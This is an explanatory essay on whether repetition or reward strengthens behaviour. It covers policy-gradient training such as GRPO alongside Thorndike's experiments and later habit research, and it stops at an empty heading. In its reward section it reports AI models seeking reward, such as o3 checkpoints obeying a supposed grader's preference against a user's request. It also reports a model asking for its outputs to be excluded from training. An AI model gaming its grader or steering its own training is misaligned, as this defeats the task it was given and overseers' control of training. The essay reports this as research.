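# Does repetition alone strengthen behaviour in neural network training?

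## What counts as repetition, and what counts as reward

A neural network learns when a training program changes its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train language models mainly by giving them text to copy, or by letting them write their own text, scoring it and changing the weights according to the score. Either way, some outputs turn up far more often than others, which raises the question of whether a behaviour grows stronger because it is repeated or only because it is rewarded. Psychologists debated the same question about animals in the early twentieth century, when Edward Thorndike's law of exercise held that use strengthens a response and his law of effect held that consequences do.

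Suppose a chatbot is being trained on school mathematics and, for unknown reasons, writes "so the kettle sings" just before its final answer in thousands of training answers. The grading program checks only whether the final number is correct, so nobody has rewarded or punished the phrase. Will the finished chatbot use it more, less, or about as often as before?

Something similar has happened, except that the behaviour was unintentionally rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI eventually found that a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to score answers containing the creatures above answers to the same problem without them, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The kettle is a cleaner puzzle because nobody rewarded it.

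### From a score to a change in the weights

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. For example, if the chatbot has only two ways to introduce its answer, "therefore" with a logit of 2 and the kettle phrase with a logit of 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. The network is called a policy when it is treated as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A policy is usually written π(y|x), the probability of output y given prompt x. Because the probabilities must add up to one, making one output more likely always makes others less likely.

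The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which for a page of text is absurdly small. Training programs therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The gradient of log π(y|x) is a list with one entry per weight, and it gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log-probability of y fastest. An update, meaning one change to the weights computed from one batch of outputs, adds up terms of this form:

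change in weights = step size × w × gradient of log π(y|x)

The step size is a small number that the developer picks. A positive w makes y more likely, a negative w makes it less likely, and a w of zero leaves its probability unchanged. In the two-phrase example, if the logits themselves are the weights and the step size is 0.1, one update on the kettle phrase with w = 1 raises its probability from 11.9% to 13.9%. With w = −1 instead, the update lowers it to 10.2%.

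Much of the difference between training methods lies in w. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, writes five families of training method as one equation of this kind and calls w the "gradient coefficient". In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the network is trained to copy chosen text, w is always 1. This is an imitation update, which raises the probability of the given text regardless of its merit. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes answers and is trained to copy only the right ones, so w is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

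In reinforcement learning (RL), w varies with the score, which makes the update reward-weighted. In the plain form of REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, w is the reward. If every reward is positive, each sampled answer's probability is pushed up, even if the answer is bad, and good answers gain only because they are pushed harder. The usual remedy is to set w to the advantage, which is the reward minus a reference score called the baseline. The advantage is positive for answers that score above the baseline and negative for those that score below it.

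PPO, an older method, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that estimates the expected reward. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the practical reason for dropping the critic, which usually requires hosting and tuning another large model. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question from the policy and uses their average reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Here are four answers to one question, three right and one wrong, with the w each would get.

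| Answer | Reward | w if SFT copied it | w in plain REINFORCE | Reward minus group average | w in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| B (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| C (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. Had A been the only right answer, the average would have been 0.25 and A's weight 1.73, three times as much for the same answer with the same reward. An advantage is a fact about the company an answer was sampled in as well as about the answer. (If all four had scored the same, all four advantages would be zero.)

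If the kettle phrase appears in answers A and D, which have weights of +0.58 and −1.73, the update on balance makes the phrase rarer, even though the phrase had no effect on the grades. If it appears in A and B instead, the update makes it more common. This kind of change, which depends on which outputs the policy happened to sample, is drift. Someone who looks at one training run and sees a verbal habit growing can easily mistake drift for an effect of repetition.

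The common formula is nearly exact for GRPO when the program makes one update per batch, as *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) derives. With several updates per batch, the policy moves away from the one that wrote the answers, so GRPO adds a correcting ratio and limits its effect. GRPO usually also includes a KL term, a penalty that pulls the policy back towards a reference copy of itself regardless of the reward. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, made a single update after each round of sampling and used a KL coefficient of 0.04. Later variants mostly change the divisor. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO discards groups whose answers all scored the same, which is why *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) can treat all three as different uses of the group's standard deviation.

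GRPO becomes SFT when w is 1 everywhere, as *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) points out. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that, with right-or-wrong rewards spread evenly over an answer's tokens, GRPO is in effect weighted supervised learning on answers labelled good and bad. The algebra is fair, but it doesn't show that RL is only copying, because the source of the text and the negative sign also matter a good deal. SFT usually copies text that somebody else selected, while GRPO trains on what the current policy has just written, so a habit the policy already has produces its own training data. Shao and colleagues compared rejection sampling from the original model with rejection sampling from the model as it changed. The two performed about equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later. The negative sign lets GRPO penalise wrong answers. In the same experiments,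 on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat the version that only copied its own right answers.

### Three claims about repetition

"Repetition strengthens behaviour" can mean at least three things about a network, and they stand or fall separately.

1. Occurrence alone strengthens a behaviour: the more often the model produces it, the likelier it becomes.
2. Any update on a behaviour strengthens it, even an update meant to penalise it.
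3. Between behaviours that earn equal reward, the more frequent one gains.

Claim (1) is false by construction, because an occurrence is the model producing an output, and producing an output changes no weights. Developers normally freeze a chatbot's weights at release. The chatbot can then write the kettle phrase a billion times without changing the phrase's probability on the next fresh prompt. The same holds during training for any answer that the program samples and then discards. The animals Thorndike studied were different, because nobody could switch off their learning between responses.

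Repetition alone can appear to strengthen behaviour in two cases. In the first, the network's earlier replies become part of the prompt, x, so a phrase used once may well recur in the same conversation. The weights don't change, and a new conversation starts without those replies. In the second, the repeated outputs do affect the weights, because someone puts them in a training dataset. According to OpenAI, this happened with the word "goblin". Rewarding a style that used the word made it appear in more of the model's training answers, developers reused some of those answers as SFT text, and training on that text made the word likelier still. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

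That is decent evidence that the loop existed and weaker evidence of how much it contributed. OpenAI found that creature words rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, which suggests that the effect of the original reward spread to other contexts. It did not publish a training run that separates this spread from the effect of copying. Even if copying caused most of the increase, that would support a claim about imitation updates, because goblins in answers that nobody fed back into training had no effect on the model.

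Claim (2) also looks false, at least in the two-phrase example, where w = −1 lowered the probability of the kettle phrase from 11.9% to 10.2%. In a real network, many outputs share the same weights, so an update that lowers one logit can change others in unintended ways. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, notes that standard methods weight a sampled action by its advantage alone, however unlikely the action was, so one rare action with a negative advantage can distort the direction of the whole update. Some penalties are also not reflected in w. If a training document quotes a falsehood and then calls it false, SFT treats both the quotation and the label as text to copy, with w = 1 on every word. Only an experiment can settle whether the model ends up believing the label or repeating the quotation.

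Claim (3) is the most plausible of the three. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the AI safety research group Geodesic, derives it for a bare softmax policy. In this setting, the average gradient on an action's logit is the action's probability times its advantage. If two actions have the same advantage but one is twice as common, its logit gets twice the gradient. While both actions do better than some alternative, the more common one increases its lead over the other. The group cautions that toy models do not prove the same effect occurs in language models.

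Even within the toy model, the result need not carry over to every habit. Geodesic's two actions are competing ways of doing well, and both can displace a worse option. A verbal tic, however, may appear as often in bad answers as in good ones and so have no advantage to multiply. The kettle phrase is probably neutral in this sense, meaning that its presence makes no difference to the reward, but even a slight tendency to accompany right answers would change that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) criticises the continued dominance of qualitative arguments in discussions of why traits spread in RL. For claims (2) and (3), at least, such arguments can settle little, and calculation and experiment are needed.

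### Reward as a multiplier

In everyday speech a reward is something the recipient gets and enjoys. The dog sits, the dog has a biscuit, and the dog sits more readily next time because it likes biscuits. Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) argues that this picture misdescribes ordinary RL, and the order of operations bears the essay out. The policy writes its answers. A separate program scores them. Another piece of code turns the scores into advantages, multiplies the gradients by them and changes the weights. At no point does anyone show the network the number. (A few designs, such as the decision transformer, do take reward as an input. SFT, REINFORCE and GRPO do not.)

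Reward is probably not something the network enjoys, because its size can change without affecting what the network learns. In plain REINFORCE, doubling every reward and halving the step size produces exactly the same new weights. In GRPO, a grader that gives 11 for a right answer and 10 for a wrong one trains the same network as a grader that gives 1 and 0, because GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation.

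Ringer compares training to breeding dogs. If a breeder keeps only the dogs that sit, after some generations the dogs will sit, though none of them ever had a biscuit. The comparison overstates things a little, because gradient training alters one network instead of choosing among many. But it is right about the important part, that an update strengthens whatever in the network led to the scored output, including parts the designer never had in mind. Ringer cites an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and when they moved it, the agent still ran right. The agent had run right in every success, so the multiplier had strengthened that behaviour along with everything else.

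A network that never receives its reward may still learn to represent it. A language model's training text includes descriptions of graders and reward functions, and if answers tailored to the grader score better, reward-weighted updates will strengthen the tendency to tailor them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in OpenAI's o3 model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took checkpoints saved at several stages of one RL run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. The documents for one copy described a grader that preferred a certain coding style and a user or developer who preferred the opposite. The documents for the other copy swapped these preferences. Later checkpoints tended to follow the grader's supposed preference more in their code, but when neither preference was attributed to a grader,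 there was little change across checkpoints. In one example, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, came across a stray note saying that the grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4.

It is unclear how general this effect is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the conflicting results. Still, the o3 result rules out the strong version of Ringer's view, that a model cannot come to act on reward because it never sees any.

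A model that guesses what its grader prefers will write different answers, which will earn different scores, but the reward still affects the weights in the same way, because the program still multiplies each gradient by w. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* documents an extreme case in which the model sometimes considered during RL what training might reinforce, and in some cases asked for an output to be excluded from training or given a negative reward. Such a request changes w only if a grader or a developer acts on it.

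## Thorndike's two laws and the experiments that divided them

Anyone who wants to know why a training program strengthened an output can open the code and find w. Psychologists who studied animals could only watch an action and what followed it, then infer from the animal's later behaviour whether performing the action or experiencing its consequence had caused any change. Edward Thorndike, who spent most of his career at Columbia University's Teachers College, at first credited both, and later ran long, tedious experiments to separate their effects.

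### Cats in boxes

In the 1890s Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat moved a bolt or stepped on a treadle, with food available after the escape. The cats tried one instinctive response after another until they happened on the right one. According to the encyclopedia entry *Thorndike, Edward*, they still made errors on later trials, but the correct response came gradually sooner. Structural Learning's *Thorndike's Theory of Learning* reports that Cat 12 took 160 seconds to escape Box A the first time and 7 seconds the twenty-fourth, with fluctuations in between. Thorndike took the slow, uneven decline as a sign of trial and error; a cat that had understood the treadle would presumably have gone straight to it.

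In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) gave two laws to explain such learning. Under the law of effect, if satisfaction accompanies or closely follows a response, the animal connects that response more firmly with the situation and becomes more likely to repeat it there. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort changes it more. Under the law of exercise, a response becomes more firmly connected with a situation the more often the animal has made it there, and the more vigorous and prolonged those responses were. In the training equation, the law of exercise puts a positive w on everything the animal does, while the law of effect makes the sign of w depend on the outcome.

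Thorndike qualified both the law of effect and the law of exercise with "other things being equal", so each law assumes that the other's influence is held equal. He considered exercise a cause in its own right. He wrote that an indifferent response made often may become more closely connected to a situation than a more satisfying response made rarely. He also wrote that a trainer can teach an animal an act without reward or punishment by getting it to perform that act much more often than any other in the same situation.

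The escape times cannot separate the two laws, because every successful push on the bolt both repeated the response and was rewarded. The unsuccessful responses are more informative. Robert Woodworth's memoir of Thorndike, hosted by the National Academy of Sciences (2024), describes a kitten that usually touched the bolt only after making a number of more natural responses. Those responses faded out over a series of trials, even though repetition alone should have favoured them because they came first and were more numerous.

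### Watson's attempt to do without satisfaction

John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, wanted a psychology of observable behaviour, and "satisfaction" sounded to him like a private feeling. He tried to explain the same learning by frequency and recency, or how often and how recently the animal had made each response. B. F. Skinner summarised the frequency argument in *What John B. Watson Meant to B. F. Skinner*, from a 1979 symposium. A rat that gets through a maze must have made every right turn but need not have made every wrong one, so over many runs it makes the right turns more often and they become a habit.

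In some mazes, the correct path is also the one repeated most. At a junction with one open path and one blind alley, a rat that chooses evenly and never enters the same alley twice in a run will, over ten runs, take the open path ten times and the alley about five. In a puzzle box, though, an animal can repeat an error many times in one trial. A kitten that claws at the bars nine times for every push on the bolt gets nine times as much practice at clawing, and counting repetitions gives no reason to expect pushing the bolt to become as frequent as clawing.

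Recency is harder to rule out. Success ends the trial, so the last thing the kitten did in the box was push the bolt, and that response should be the freshest when it is next put there. Thorndike had imagined four boxes in which turning a button opened the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. He expected a cat to learn the first box fastest and almost certainly never to learn the last. He was illustrating the effect of delayed satisfaction, but a cat that waits five hundred seconds will do plenty of other things after turning the button, so Watson could have predicted the same failure from recency. Separating the two theories required an experiment with a great deal of repetition and no outcome.

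### Drawing lines without seeing them

Thorndike returned to the problem with human subjects. Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, describes the best-known experiment, in which blindfolded people drew hundreds of four-inch lines without being told how they were doing. The lengths they drew most often at the start did not become more common, and their lines did not usually become more uniform. When Thorndike told people the actual length of each line, they improved.

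Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues (1928) report a version with fuller numbers in *Adult Learning*. They wanted to compare age groups, and chose the task because earlier schooling would help so little with it. Twelve people aged 20 to 24 and twelve aged 35 or over sat blindfolded at a drawing board and, on command, jerked a pencil away from a straight edge to make a line of three, four, five or six inches. Each person first drew 600 lines without feedback. Over the next seven sessions they drew 600 a day, and after each line the experimenter said only "right" or "wrong". "Right" meant within about an eighth of an inch of the target for the shortest line and a quarter of an inch for the others. A few days later everyone drew a final 600 lines, again without feedback.

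| Share of lines within the tolerance | Before, no comment | Last session with "right" and "wrong" | Afterwards, no comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–24 | 11.4% | 59% | 30% |
| Aged 35 or over | 15.0% | 49% | 21% |

Much of the gain disappeared when the announcements stopped. Some of that loss may be forgetting, but the commands also came in runs of four to eight for the same length, so a person who had just heard "right" could try to repeat the movement. The two silent sessions give a better measure of lasting change. From the first to the second, the younger group's average error on the four-inch line fell from 1.00 to 0.44 inches, and the older group's from 0.91 to 0.63. One woman reduced hers from 0.93 to 0.13 after 4,500 announced trials at each length.

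The 1928 experiment had no group that drew 4,200 lines in silence between the two tests, so on its own it cannot show that the announcements, rather than the practice, caused the gain. The four-inch lines drawn in silence provide that comparison, though the procedure was different.

Thorndike reasoned, as many people would, that a cause should have some effect when it acts alone. Exercise alone had done almost nothing over hundreds of trials, while a one-word consequence changed people's drawing within days, so he admitted that he had been wrong about exercise. According to Hearst, Thorndike's revised position was that mere exercise might play some role, but that a response mainly has to occur so that the law of effect can operate on it.

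### Does no improvement mean no strengthening?

Thorndike checked whether the lengths people drew most often became more frequent, because he saw that accuracy was the wrong measure of the effect of exercise. If someone's idea of four inches is really five, exercise should entrench the five-inch line and leave the drawings as inaccurate as ever.

It still depends on how strength determines behaviour, which the 1911 law left open. Suppose a person draws either a short line, with strength 6, or a long one, with strength 4. The chance of drawing each is its share of the total strength, and each repetition adds one to the strength of the line drawn. The next hundred lines will on average include sixty short and forty long, which brings the strengths to 66 and 44. Both habits are now eleven times as strong, but the short line still turns up 60% of the time, so an experimenter who counts lines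 will see no change.

If we use softmax instead, with the same starting strengths as logits, the short line begins at 88%, gains strength faster than the long one and soon displaces it. Thorndike's flat result is therefore decent evidence against exercise combined with a rule like softmax, but not against exercise combined with simple proportions.

Under the proportional rule, the added strength would show up only against a competing response that nobody had practised. A third length with strength 1 would have had a 9% chance of being drawn before the hundred repetitions and less than a 1% chance after them. To test this, an experimenter could have some people repeat a response in silence, reward everyone for a different one, and see whether the silent practice slows the switch. The people in the 1928 study changed readily enough after drawing 600 lines in silence, but everyone had drawn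 them, so nobody knows how quickly they would have changed without the practice.

Boredom and fatigue could also have cancelled a small gain from practice. The line-drawing experiment does show that adults who repeat a simple movement hundreds of times with no feedback don't noticeably settle into a narrower habit. The repetition may still leave some other trace, and Thorndike soon had reason to think that it did.

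### Does "wrong" undo anything?

The 1911 law of effect held that punishment weakens behaviour just as reward strengthens it. Thorndike tested this with long lists of words. People answered each word with a number or another word, and the experimenter said "right" or "wrong". Thorndike then counted how often they gave the same answers on later passes through the list. People repeated an answer more often after hearing "right", but they did not seem to repeat it any less often after hearing "wrong".

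Thorndike found much the same with chicks. Each chick chose among three alleys. One led to a minute of what he called "freedom, food, and company", and each of the others led to thirty seconds of confinement. Reward reliably strengthened a choice, while confinement did little to weaken one. The comparison was hardly fair, because thirty seconds alone is a mild punishment compared with the reward. Thorndike's son Robert, who ran many of the trials, also recalled that chicks were often reluctant to enter any alley just after a punishment. Those trials were recorded as non-responses and excluded, which would have hidden some of the effect of punishment.

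Thorndike then withdrew the punishment half of his law. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, reports that Thorndike now believed a punished connection gains more strength from occurring than it loses from the punishment. Postman calls this "an implicit resurrection of the law of exercise". The position is awkward because Thorndike had found, from hundreds of lines drawn without feedback, that repetition does almost nothing, yet he now held that making a wrong guess once strengthens it enough to outweigh the punishment.

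The claim depended on Thorndike's baseline, the rate at which he assumed people would repeat an answer anyway. (In RL, the baseline is instead a reference score.) With five possible answers, he expected people to repeat each one 20% of the time by chance, and he treated anything above that as strengthening. But people prefer some answers to others. Suppose people choose one answer 35% of the time even when nobody comments on it, and repeat it 27% of the time after hearing "wrong". The punished answer would seem stronger against Thorndike's 20% baseline, even though people now give it less often than the 35% expected without any comment.

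According to Postman, experimenters who measured the natural rate of repetition found that saying "wrong" after an answer weakens it about as much as saying "right" strengthens it. Thorndike and his associates also allowed for people's preferences for certain answers and still found no weakening, so these corrections did not settle the dispute.

J. M. Stephens tried another comparison, following some answers with an event that carried no information, such as a flash of light or a nonsense syllable. Against that standard reward and punishment worked in opposite directions. Thorndike's own group found that people repeated an answer more often after a meaningless click than after "wrong", which looks like evidence that "wrong" does some weakening. The group replied that people had probably taken the click as approval and rewarded themselves. Postman thought this came dangerously close to begging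 the question, and I find it hard to disagree

 with that: if any outcome can count as a hidden reward, no experiment can ever catch repetition working alone.

Two other features of the word lists made "wrong" seem to have little effect. First, the answers were weak to begin with, so "wrong" could not weaken them much further. Stephens found that it clearly weakened answers that started out strong. Second, each word had several possible answers, so "wrong" gave the learner less information than "right". With five equally likely answers, "right" identifies the correct one and supplies about 2.3 bits of information (a fair coin toss supplies one bit), while "wrong" rules out one answer and supplies about 0.3. When Dand equalised the number of right and wrong alternatives, "wrong" had a definite weakening effect.

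### The spread of effect

In 1933, Thorndike published what he thought was his most significant discovery. People guessed a number from 1 to 10 for each word on a list. The experimenter called one guess "right", say the fifth, and the guesses around it "wrong". On a later pass, people repeated wrong guesses close to the right one in the list more often than those further away, whether they came before or after it. Thorndike could see no logical reason to prefer one wrong answer to another, so he concluded that reward acts automatically and strengthens nearby responses too.

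This complicates Thorndike's own appeal to occurrence alone. A wrong guess next to the rewarded one and a wrong guess five places away have both occurred once and both been called "wrong", so occurrence cannot explain why people repeat the nearer one more often. Some of the repetition Thorndike attributed to occurrence may also have come from the reward for a nearby guess.

Hearst reports that psychologists still accept the effect for the items just after the rewarded one but not for those before it, and usually explain it by the similarity of neighbouring positions in a list. Thorndike had considered that explanation and believed he could rule it out. Guessing habits might also contribute, since somebody who tends to say 7 after 4 will probably say 7 again after repeating a rewarded 4.

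### Dunlap and the deliberate mistake

In 1928 the American psychologist Knight Dunlap pointed out that a single occurrence of a response might raise, leave unchanged or lower the probability of that response the next time the same stimulus appears. He called these possibilities the alpha, beta and gamma hypotheses. The law of exercise is the alpha hypothesis. Dunlap favoured beta for most learning, and thought that whatever accompanied the response, such as the learner's thoughts and wishes, produced the learning.

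If so, repetition might help to break a habit as well as to make one. Dunlap often typed "hte" for "the", so he deliberately practised typing "hte" while firmly thinking of it as a mistake he would stop making. He reported that the error went away, and called the method negative practice. Other psychologists tried it on typists' errors, on stammering and in mazes, with mixed results. Some typists got rid of errors by rehearsing them, but negative practice did not consistently work better than the usual remedy of practising the correct word.

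Even a clean success would not establish gamma. Typing "hte" deliberately is a different act from typing it by accident in the middle of a sentence, and a typist who has done it two hundred times may have learned to notice it. The successes do count against alpha in its simplest form, because people made a movement repeatedly and then made it less often. Postman wrote that continued repetition probably weakens a response about as often as repeating a successful response strengthens it.

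### Guthrie, Hull and Tolman

By the 1940s three American psychologists had given incompatible accounts of what a repetition does. Edwin Guthrie held that an animal learns a movement by making it while a stimulus is present, and that one pairing forms the connection at full strength. Reward matters only indirectly, by taking the animal out of the situation before it can do something else there and overwrite what it has just learned. In this, Guthrie follows Watson's emphasis on recency. He explained punishment in a similar way: "It is what the punishment makes an organism do that counts".

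Guthrie argued that one-trial learning is compatible with the gradual improvement of someone practising the piano, because a skill consists of many movements, each tied to many cues. Suppose a situation contains a hundred cues and the animal notices a random twenty on each trial. Each cue attaches completely the first time the animal notices it. After one trial 20% of the cues are attached, after two 36%, after three 49% and after ten 89%, so the animal improves smoothly even though each connection forms in a single trial.

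Clark Hull kept the idea that connections strengthen gradually, but made the strengthening depend on reward. In his theory, a response gains habit strength only if it is closely followed by a reduction in some need, such as hunger, or by a stimulus the animal has learned to associate with such a reduction. Each rewarded repetition adds a fixed fraction of the difference between the current habit strength and its maximum. If that fraction is a fifth, habit strength rises to 20%, 36% and then 49% of the maximum, the same figures as in the example for Guthrie. Even a smooth learning curve therefore cannot show whether Hull or Guthrie was right.

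Guthrie and Hull disagree about what happens without a reward. Guthrie would expect the connection to form anyway. Hull would expect no gain in habit strength and a loss of performance, because he held that every response also produces a kind of inhibition that resembles fatigue. This inhibition builds up with effort and fades with rest, though some of it can become a lasting habit of not responding. An unrewarded response that an animal repeats quickly should therefore weaken, then partly recover after a break. Hull can use this to explain negative practice, and also Thorndike's line-drawers, if inhibition hid whatever else was going on. The second explanation is rather convenient and would need support from a test after rest.

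Edward Tolman thought that both men were wrong about what an animal learns. In an experiment he and Charles Honzik published in 1930, one group of rats explored a maze for ten days without finding food at the end, then found some on the eleventh. From the next day, they made about as few errors as rats that had found food all along. Tolman called this latent learning, meaning that the rats had learned the layout during the unrewarded days but had no reason to use it until they found food.

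Latent learning is hard for Hull's theory to explain because the rats learned without any obvious reduction of a need, though his defenders could reply that being lifted out of the maze was itself a small reward. It also gives little support to the law of exercise. During those ten days, the rats entered blind alleys as well as the correct paths. If each entry had strengthened the tendency to repeat it, they would have had ten days of bad habits to unlearn, but they dropped the errors almost at once.

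Tolman, Hall and Bretnall challenged the law of effect more directly in "A disproof of the law of effect". Postman reports that adding an electric shock to the signal for a correct response did not significantly slow learning, while adding one to the signal for an error slowed it. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that the shock mainly drew attention to the response it followed, and that attention to correct responses helps learning while attention to errors does not. Other laboratories got different results depending on the strength of the shock and the task.

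None of the three left repetition much of the role Thorndike had given it in 1911, which was to strengthen a response a little each time, whatever the result. Modern models of habit, including the one in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025), have revived the idea as a measurable tendency to repeat past actions regardless of reward.

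## Repetition without reward in later human and animal studies

Thorndike gave up the idea that repetition alone strengthens behaviour, but it survived in the way psychologists define a habit. An experimenter might let a rat press a lever for food thousands of times, then pair the food with illness so that the rat no longer values it. If the rat keeps pressing, psychologists call the pressing a habit, because the lever seems to trigger it directly, regardless of the outcome.

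The standard computer models of habits did not fit that definition because they used model-free reinforcement learning, in which an animal stores an expected reward for each action and corrects it after every outcome. Such an animal reacts slowly when the food loses its value, but it still relies on predicted reward. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, explains that if pressing delays the food, a model-free learner can discover that doing nothing brings more reward, and should stop. But animals with a well-practised habit tend to keep pressing.

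In *Habits without values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) modelled habits as forming through repeated actions, regardless of expected reward. Shenhav told the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald that "repeating an action will lead you to do that more" (*Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward*, 2019).

### A habit strength with no reward in it

For each action in a given situation, the model keeps a habit strength, H. After every trial it changes H as follows:

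new H = old H + α × (a − old H)

Here a is 1 for the action the animal took and 0 for every other action, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the action prediction error, which is large when the animal does something it rarely does in that situation. H therefore moves towards 1 for the chosen action and towards 0 for the rest, and over time becomes a running average of how often the animal takes each action. This is Hull's growth curve without his condition that a reward must follow.

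A separate goal-directed controller learns what each action leads to. In Collingwood's simplified version, it keeps a value, Q, for each action and corrects the Q of the chosen action in the same way, with the reward in place of *a*. In the following example, a rat has two levers, A and B, both learning rates are 0.2, and all the numbers start at zero.

| Trial | Lever pressed | Food | H for A | H for B | Q for A | Q for B |
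|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The second press on A brought no food, so A's expected reward (Q) fell, but its habit strength (H) rose. By the end, A had the higher habit strength even though B had the higher expected reward.

An arbiter decides how much each counts. It gives more weight to habit when the H values lie far apart, meaning that the animal has a settled routine, and less when the Q values lie far apart, meaning that the choice of action matters a good deal for reward. The model multiplies H and Q by scaling factors, adds them in the arbiter's proportions and puts the totals through softmax. If both scaling factors are 10 and the weights are equal, the rat's next press is on A with a probability of 56%. If habit has only a fifth of the weight, the figure is 46%. (The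 arbiter may be dispensable. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, explain conflicts between habits and goals by letting both feed continuously into one decision process.)

In this model, repetition alone strengthens a behaviour only if habit has enough influence on choice, even though the law of exercise is written into the equations. When two levers never give a reward and the arbiter's setting is held fixed, the drive to press each lever is its H times a constant k. If k is below 2, any preference created by a chance run of presses on one lever fades, and the rat returns on average to pressing both equally. Above 2, the preference grows, and at k = 3 the rat ends up pressing one lever about 93% of the time, only because it pressed that lever more at the start.

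The model reproduces several findings from animal experiments. With enough training, simulated animals keep pressing after the food loses its value, and also after the experimenter breaks the connection between pressing and food. Habits also form sooner on interval schedules than on ratio schedules, as they do in rats. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so faster pressing brings more food. On an interval schedule, food comes for the first press after a certain time, so extra presses bring almost no additional food. The Q values for fast and slow pressing are then close together, and the arbiter gives habit more weight.

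*Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, simulates a task in which action A is rewarded half the time and B never, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed values soon become higher for B, but the habit strengths stay higher for A until long after the swap, because they can shift towards B only once the simulated animal is already choosing B consistently. The habit controller strengthens every action taken, including those the goal-directed controller chose, so a deliberate choice can become a habit.

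These results all come from simulations, and a model given a rule for repeating actions is expected to repeat them. Its success shows that such a rule could produce the animals' behaviour. To show that animals or people have such a rule, an experimenter needs to find repetition that reward doesn't explain.

### Choosing what one has practised

In ordinary life, people repeat actions that are rewarded, so frequency and reward rise together. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. Participants chose between pairs of geometric shapes, each worth a fixed number of points, for 160 trials a day over five days. Two shapes might both be worth 5 points, but one usually appeared beside a 3-point shape and the other beside a 7-point shape, so anyone trying to earn points would choose the first often and the second rarely. On the last day,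 the two shapes appeared together for the first time, and participants had 800 milliseconds to pick one.

Nebe and colleagues analysed data from 213 people and found that they were more likely to pick a shape the more often they had chosen it before. The effect was reliable but modest. An increase of one standard deviation in past choices multiplied the odds of picking a shape by about 1.25, which would raise an even chance to 56%, while an increase of one standard deviation in value multiplied the odds by more than nine. People also made familiar choices faster, but they did not report liking the shapes any better.

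Fitting equations to the whole sequence of choices gives a less clear result from the same data. A model that learned only from reward did better for 159 people, a model that added a count of past choices did better for 18, and neither was clearly better for 36. Nebe and colleagues then tried a version in which the weights on reward and past choices had to add up to ten, and it beat the reward-only model decisively for 211 people. This version appears to be a special case of the combined model, and a special case cannot fit better than the full model. The scoring favours a model with one fewer parameter, but only by about seven points here. Unless the two versions differed in some other way, the reversal probably comes from the fitting procedure, and the simple comparison of equal-valued shapes is better evidence.

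A second task gave no points. A frame marked which of two figures people should select, and for one pair it marked the same figure 80% of the time. After 600 trials with each pair, people chose freely. Nebe and colleagues conclude that habits may arise without external reinforcement. "External" is a sensible qualification, since people may well find it satisfying to follow an instruction correctly, just as Thorndike's subjects may have taken a click for approval.

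In two experiments reported in *The Effect of Number of Prior Operant Repetitions on Choice Behavior* (2007), Laurilyn Jones and Francis Mechner had people practise equivalent keystroke sequences different numbers of times, in ratios from 25:50 to 300:750, then recorded which ones they chose. In a later experiment of theirs, people most often chose the sequences they had performed most often in training. But some sequences may be more comfortable to type. In *Kinesthetic operant bias in keyboard-based choice behavior* (2015), Jones and Mechner warn researchers about such built-in preferences and include an experiment they originally designed to measure the effect of practice. Experimenters can address the problem by varying which sequence each person practises more.

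### A small bias in a grid game

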